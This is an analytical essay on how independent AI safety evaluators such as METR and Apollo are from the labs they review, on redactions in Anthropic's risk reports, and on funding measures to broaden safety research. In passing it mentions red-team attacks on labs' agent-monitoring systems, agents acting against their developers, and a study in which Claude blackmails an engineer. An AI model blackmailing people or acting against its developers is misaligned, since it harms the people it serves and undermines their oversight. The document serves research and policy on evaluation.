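OpenAI can still influence what Apollo finds. In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo could then honestly report that its results were inconclusive, but a careless reader could take that as reassuring.

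The public learned about the limits on Apollo Research's access because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe them. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. The right doesn't give Apollo any more access, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to present a narrow inspection as a thorough one.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a different kind of tie, because Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so a skeptic could worry that Goodfire's report on OpenAI is too harsh, whereas the usual worry is that an evaluator will be too kind to the company it studies.

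### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's recent work on Anthropic is the best test so far of what a dependent evaluator can publish. Anthropic issues regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviews parts of them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the small sample and the wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. For an updated review, METR used five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

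Anthropic went on to give METR deeper access from 12 August to 29 October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, headcount, test scores and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

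METR published the result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The same day, METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

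METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says they may already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the policy's threshold for accelerated research, because of what it expected from future models. METR's review may or may not have affected that decision.

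METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic on a matter that investors and governments cared about, and could reveal that the private report was less certain than the public one. But Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of what might stop research from speeding up further.

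METR was able to say where the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing. The evidence they can examine is mainly an analysis of test scores, which grew about 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Someone who doubts that the true figure is near 2 can't check the evidence that persuaded METR.

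Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing such information in a report on the dangers of rapid progress could add to those dangers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

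How much a lab redacts seems to depend on the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The November question was largely about how a company trains better models, which has little to do with whether it could catch a misbehaving agent. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to publish full evidence on safety questions whose answers are also trade secrets, such as how quickly AI can improve itself.

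The assessment only partly tests the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. METR had started two months earlier, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the announcement described only narrow redactions. METR also worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models. A later report could show whether employee-like access changes the redaction terms or METR's use of unreleased models.

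### How independent is METR?

METR depends on the labs for access and for free use of models, which it acknowledges receiving from several companies. It doesn't depend on them for money. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the rules for financial auditors, which generally bar auditors from examining the books of anyone they have lived with or dated.

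Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. The law places government examiners inside banks, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them. METR has only the authority that Anthropic gives it, and Anthropic could take it away.

These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its November criticism. METR has also found faults that a company might prefer to keep quiet. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

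This record shows that METR's ties don't prevent it from criticising the labs. But no lab has yet put METR in a position where it expected a report to end all its access, so the record doesn't show what it would publish then. METR would also face more pressure if the risk were high and an unfavourable report could delay a product worth billions of dollars.

A lab could also influence the results by choosing which evaluators to admit. Suppose ten equally honest evaluators study the same danger, and their estimates of its probability are 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 10. Their average is 5.5 per cent. If the lab invites only the three with the lowest estimates, the public will hear an average of 2 per cent, although nobody has changed a number or suppressed a report. This is Holman and Bruner's selection effect applied to access instead of funding. Anthropic's choice of METR is some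 evidence against such selection in this case, since METR had criticised the company's reasoning only months before.

### Do ties to a company change the findings?

The best evidence on whether researchers can stay independent comes from medicine. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 company trials would.

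Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company studies and other studies on most of the usual checks of quality, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. Company studies did better on *blinding*, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The evidence on reports of harm was too uncertain to show a difference.

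A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by testing its drug against a weak competitor or one given at a poorly chosen dose. Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. The overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90 per cent of the company-sponsored trials. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which company sponsored them.

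The closest parallel in AI is a lab that evaluates its own model with tests it designed. An outside evaluator who takes no money from the lab is in a different position, so we can't use the Cochrane figures to estimate how biased METR or Apollo might be. But the figures do show that a study can be biased even when its methods look honest, so it is worth asking who chose the comparison.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) argue more directly in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that technology companies have used university funding as the tobacco industry did, to look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, affect scientists' questions and plans, and find sympathetic academics. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the Abdallas' finding that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had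 at some time received money from a big technology company or worked for one.

The comparison with tobacco research has several weaknesses. If nearly everyone in a field has taken industry money, having taken it can't explain why only some people reach conclusions that companies like. The count also treats someone who once had a student job at Google the same as someone whose laboratory depends on Google. And tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the dangers of their product, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warn that theirs could be catastrophic. An AI company may still prefer warnings that make its own work seem necessary, but that bias is different from denial and can't be measured by counting grants.

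Casper and colleagues report that an article calling for AI policy to rest on strong evidence didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors had connections to companies, including Meta. In October 2024 its authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers deserved to know, but the omission doesn't show that company ties had changed anybody's opinion. The five may have held the same view before they joined the companies, and twelve others signed the article too.

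For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 in 2026. Three interviewees, including the policy manager quoted earlier on deference to the labs, raised concerns about the rigour or neutrality of industry research. The manager said that labs have commercial reasons to make their models look extremely robust. One of those who worried about commercial influence worked in industry. But one interviewee also valued companies' data and wanted companies to do research in a more academic way.

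*Studying People to Study AI* was mainly about why so little AI research involves human participants. Bo and colleagues recruited their 17 interviewees mostly through one conference, and only one worked in industry. Some interviewees distrusted the labs' findings, but the study didn't compare those findings with anyone else's, so it can't show whether the distrust is justified.

No published study seems to show that ties to a lab have changed the findings of AI safety research. But nobody seems to have compared research done with and without such ties, as Lundh and colleagues did for medicine, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the ties are harmless. The comparison would be difficult because people might disagree about which findings favour a lab, whereas in a drug trial everyone can agree on which result the sponsor wanted. For example, a paper showing that Claude will blackmail an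 engineer is bad publicity for Claude, but it also helps Anthropic's reputation for finding such faults. And for the questions that need the deepest access, there are no untied researchers to compare with, since everyone who has seen the evidence saw it with the lab's permission.

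## What could widen the range of questions studied?

Outside researchers can study many neglected questions without a lab's permission, but they still need money, tools and a reason to prefer those questions to popular ones. A remedy has to address whatever leads a researcher to follow the labs. Free computing power won't change the topic of a student who copies the labs because she trusts their judgement. Nor will a government's rival list of problems sway a student who uses a lab's tools because they save her ten months.

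| Measure | Cause it addresses | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas from governments and international groups | Herding | In use, effect on topics unmeasured |
| Public computing and models | Steering by tools | In use, effect on topics unmeasured |
| Grants reserved for particular questions | Steering by money | Measured in biomedicine, not in AI safety |
| Longer or larger grants | Pressure to publish quickly | Survey about hypothetical grants |
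| Extra weight for proposals that divide reviewers | Herding among reviewers | Effect on funding decisions estimated for biomedicine |
| Limits on one donor's share | Dependence on one funder | Only proposed |
| Disclosure of ties | Hidden influence | Common in medicine, effect on topics unmeasured |

### Agendas from governments and international groups

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million after more partners joined. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of that. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business supplied computing power, and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, sits on the advisory board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. So labs helped pay for this agenda, but the institute wrote it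 and ran the selection.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets the goals of preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that don't try. Anthropic's list of recommended research covers both problems, and the institute suggests that applicants look for ideas in the lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Neither of the institute's goals includes discrimination, job losses or whether a lab should slow down.

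The UK AISI Alignment Project's agenda differs from the labs' lists mainly in the disciplines it draws on. It has separate questions for each discipline, running roughly from theory to experiments. An early reader found it "surprisingly theoretical / broad" because it included information theory, game theory and cognitive science (*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*).

The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60. It picked out three to illustrate the range:

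- LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Training gives the checker as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what changes when a system can deliberately forget.
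- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model will result.

LawZero is working on safety by design, which the labs have mostly left to others. The economists bring methods that few safety researchers have. The fund therefore seems to have widened the range of approaches more than the range of problems. But Bergemann and Morris might have done similar work without the grant. To find out whether the grants changed what people studied, the institute could compare the later topics of the 60 applicants who got money with those of the 41 finalists who didn't.

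The £27 million (about $36 million) is less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving gave in 2025, and the grants may not be repeated soon. When the UK AI Security Institute announced them, it planned to take new applications that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

A smaller British programme funds questions further from the labs' lists. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes grants of up to £200,000 for research on what happens when organisations build AI into healthcare, energy grids and other systems that society relies on. These questions are closer to the gaps critics complain about, but the programme has about a seventh of the Alignment Project's money.

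The 2025 Singapore Consensus appears to have no grants of its own. Over 100 people from academia, industry and government agreed on its priorities at a meeting on 26 April 2025, according to Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). They came from 11 countries (*Strengthening global AI Safety*). According to MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025), the expert committee that developed the report included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Dawn Song, and the report's three areas are assessing risk, developing safe systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.

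Those broad headings overlap heavily with the labs' lists. Anthropic also wants better ways to measure what models can do, to supervise them and to control them. The third area leaves more room to study how AI products affect their users, if researchers choose to.

A group that seeks consensus also tends to leave out questions its members disagree about. A question that 60 per cent of them think is vital and 40 per cent think is pointless will probably not make the list, whereas one that everyone finds mildly useful will. People from industry took part in the Singapore meeting. An agenda written this way can give useful support to work that most experts already accept, but it is a poor way to find questions that labs would rather avoid.

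Researchers may also need encouragement to disagree with prominent people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay et al., 2019) studied what happened to fields after a star scientist died. Outsiders moved in, drew on different earlier work, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. Apparently, the prospect of challenging a leading figure had been enough to deter them, without the stars using their control of money or journals to keep them out. If the same is true in AI safety, funders could explicitly ask for work that tests or contradicts a lab's favoured method.

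### Public computing and models

Many researchers study small models even when better ones are available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, about 61 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on a standard multiple-choice exam, where guessing gives about 25 per cent. Cost is one likely reason. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte graphics chips that well-equipped university groups use, and someone has to make those chips work together.

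The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared computing service that removes much of this burden. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says it gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and NDIF runs it on a large model that is already loaded and shared by many people.

For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and increased the activation of three of its neurons, which made it continue with a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of code in their software, and one added setting runs the experiment on NDIF's computers instead of the user's own.

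NDIF makes nearly every method of studying a model's internals cheaper, while Gemma Scope did so for only one. Researchers can use NDIF to read a model's activity, change it or train something new on it, so they have less reason to choose a method just because a lab has already paid for it. NDIF doesn't help with questions that need companies' usage data.

The service is free, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the computing to people with a US affiliation or collaborator. Anyone in the world with suitable hardware can use the software. The project's website lists 32 papers that used the service, enough to show demand. Nobody seems to have checked whether their topics are more varied than those of other interpretability papers.

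NDIF still depends on companies for its best models. Its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. If companies stopped publishing weights, researchers could keep using the old models but would fall further behind. Publicly funded models reduce this dependence. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters. They published its training data as well as its weights, so outsiders can trace a behaviour back to the text that may have caused it, which they can't do with Llama.

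The United States also has a broader programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that the programme began as a pilot in January 2024 and is becoming permanent, with an operations centre that two university supercomputing centres will run. Its private partners include OpenAI, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so even public infrastructure relies partly on companies. The National Science Foundation's 2025 grant cancellations included work on detecting deepfakes, so researchers who replace a lab's support with a government's may face a different risk, that of losing their grants.

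### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A funder could reserve grants for questions that labs have little reason to support, such as when a lab should delay a product. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long done something similar. Most of its applicants propose their own topics, but it also requests applications on topics it chooses. Staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", meaning areas where the NIH has no active grants.

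Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a different topic. First, Myers measured how similar each request was to each scientist's earlier publications, using a formula for the similarity of two documents *a* and *b*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

Here *w*(*j*, *a*) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. This weight is higher if the document mentions the topic often and other documents rarely do. Two papers that both discuss the Zika virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss patients.

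Next, Myers looked at about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a request, and recorded whether the scientist had applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on several things at once:

chance of applying = *F*(similarity) + *G*(money) + *δ* × (expected rivals) + other factors

*F* and *G* describe how much similarity and money matter, and *δ* describes how much competition puts people off. Comparing *F* with *G* shows how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity. According to Myers's online appendix, the model predicted the number of rivals from how well each request matched other scientists' past work. The number of actual applicants would have been misleading, because an attractive request draws both the scientist and the rivals.

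Getting scientists to change what they study takes a lot of money. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, which says that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a shift of this size qualitatively small. For a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between working next on a dengue vaccine and working next on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

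Those figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. If they applied to each scientist's grant, a funder with $10 million a year could support 30 scientists who already worked close to a neglected question, but only seven or eight who had to move one standard deviation to reach it. The change may also be temporary. ACSH, a US science advocacy group, says in its summary of the earlier version that many scientists returned to their main interests when the award ended.

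Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI safety, where switching topics probably costs less. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000. A safety researcher can study a new topic on the same computers. Interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders within months, but that topic was close to their existing work. The same people would need years to become useful on product liability or the economics of slowing down AI development, and a grant can't buy that knowledge directly.

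The result suggests that funders should look for people whose work is already close to a neglected question, even if they have never heard of AI safety. The Alignment Project did this when it funded economists to work on economics. Doctoral students are another option, because they have little published work to move away from.

If it takes this much money to get established scientists to change topics, the roughly $30 million that labs have put into direct grants can't have persuaded many professors to change what they study. It more likely helped people who already liked the labs' questions and influenced students who had not yet chosen a topic.

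### Rules for awarding grants

Changing the terms of a grant may be cheaper than reserving it for a topic. In a nationally representative survey, Myers and Tham (2023, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*) asked academics how hypothetical grants of random size and length would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not people without job security. Longer and larger grants both made researchers care less about speed. A long grant might therefore help a professor take up an unfashionable safety question, but a junior researcher may need a secure job first. Researchers could behave differently with real grants.

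Funders can also change how they treat disagreement among reviewers. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5. One gets four 3s, and the other gets two 5s and two 1s. The averages are the same, but the second is more likely to be either excellent or useless. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that expert scientists value some disagreement, though less when budgets are tight. They estimated that taking this into account in a process like the NIH's would change marginal funding decisions for 10 per cent of projects. The effect could be larger in AI safety, where reviewers disagree about which dangers are real.

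A limit on any one donor's share is harder to recommend. Suppose a nonprofit gets $3 million a year from Coefficient Giving and $1 million from everyone else. Under a 50 per cent limit, it would have to raise another $2 million elsewhere or give up $2 million, half its budget. The easiest new donors to find may be people who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so the limit could make the nonprofit depend more on the labs. Large donors can avoid this problem by dividing their money among independent grantmakers.

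Disclosing ties costs much less, but it doesn't give anyone a new reason to study a neglected question. It mainly lets others compare the topics of researchers with and without lab support, as Fabbri and colleagues' review did for health. Disclosing only that someone has "industry ties" would help little, because most people in the field have some. Authors would need to state how much money, computing power or access they received, and who could have refused to provide it.

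A funder could test most of these rules by random assignment. The Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* proposes that the NIH randomly assign proposals to two tracks, one of which favours new investigators and people with only one grant. A safety funder could do the same, with one track favouring neglected topics, and compare what each track had produced after a few years.

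### The case against intervening

A public funder can also lead many researchers to the same questions. More than 460 institutions responded to the Alignment Project's single list of priorities. The institute warns that some topics on the list have more detail only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, but applicants may still favor those topics because they are easier to write about. A student who finds the same problem on both Anthropic's list and the institute's might also see this as two independent endorsements, even though the institute refers its readers to Anthropic's list for ideas.

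Politics can distort public agendas too. Myers describes how the US Congress asks the NIH for research on particular diseases, partly in response to lobbying. NIH staff dilute this influence by making their requests to researchers broad. After the Zika outbreak, for example, the request that included a Zika vaccine also covered many other viruses and bacteria. The Alignment Project is similarly willing to fund ideas outside its list, which reduces the risk of researchers crowding into the same questions if reviewers choose such ideas.

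Supporting variety for its own sake can also waste money on weak projects. In the earlier example with 20 researchers, the best split was close to 14 on the favourite and 6 on a long shot, but only because the long shot had a 30 per cent chance of working with unlimited effort. If that chance were below about 3 per cent, moving even one person to the long shot would lower the field's chance of success. So a question's unpopularity alone doesn't justify funding it. Targeted grants needn't attract weak researchers, though. Myers found that the scientists who pursued them tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

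Short timelines strengthen the case for concentration. If a researcher needs a year to learn a new subject, switching takes up a tenth of the time available when the deadline is ten years away, but half when it is two years away. Public programmes are also slow to start. The American research resource took more than two and a half years to go from pilot to operations centre. But some neglected questions become more urgent as time runs out. A funder who expects decisive systems within two years has good reason to stop funding agent foundations, and equally good reason to start funding research on how much a six-month delay would improve safety.
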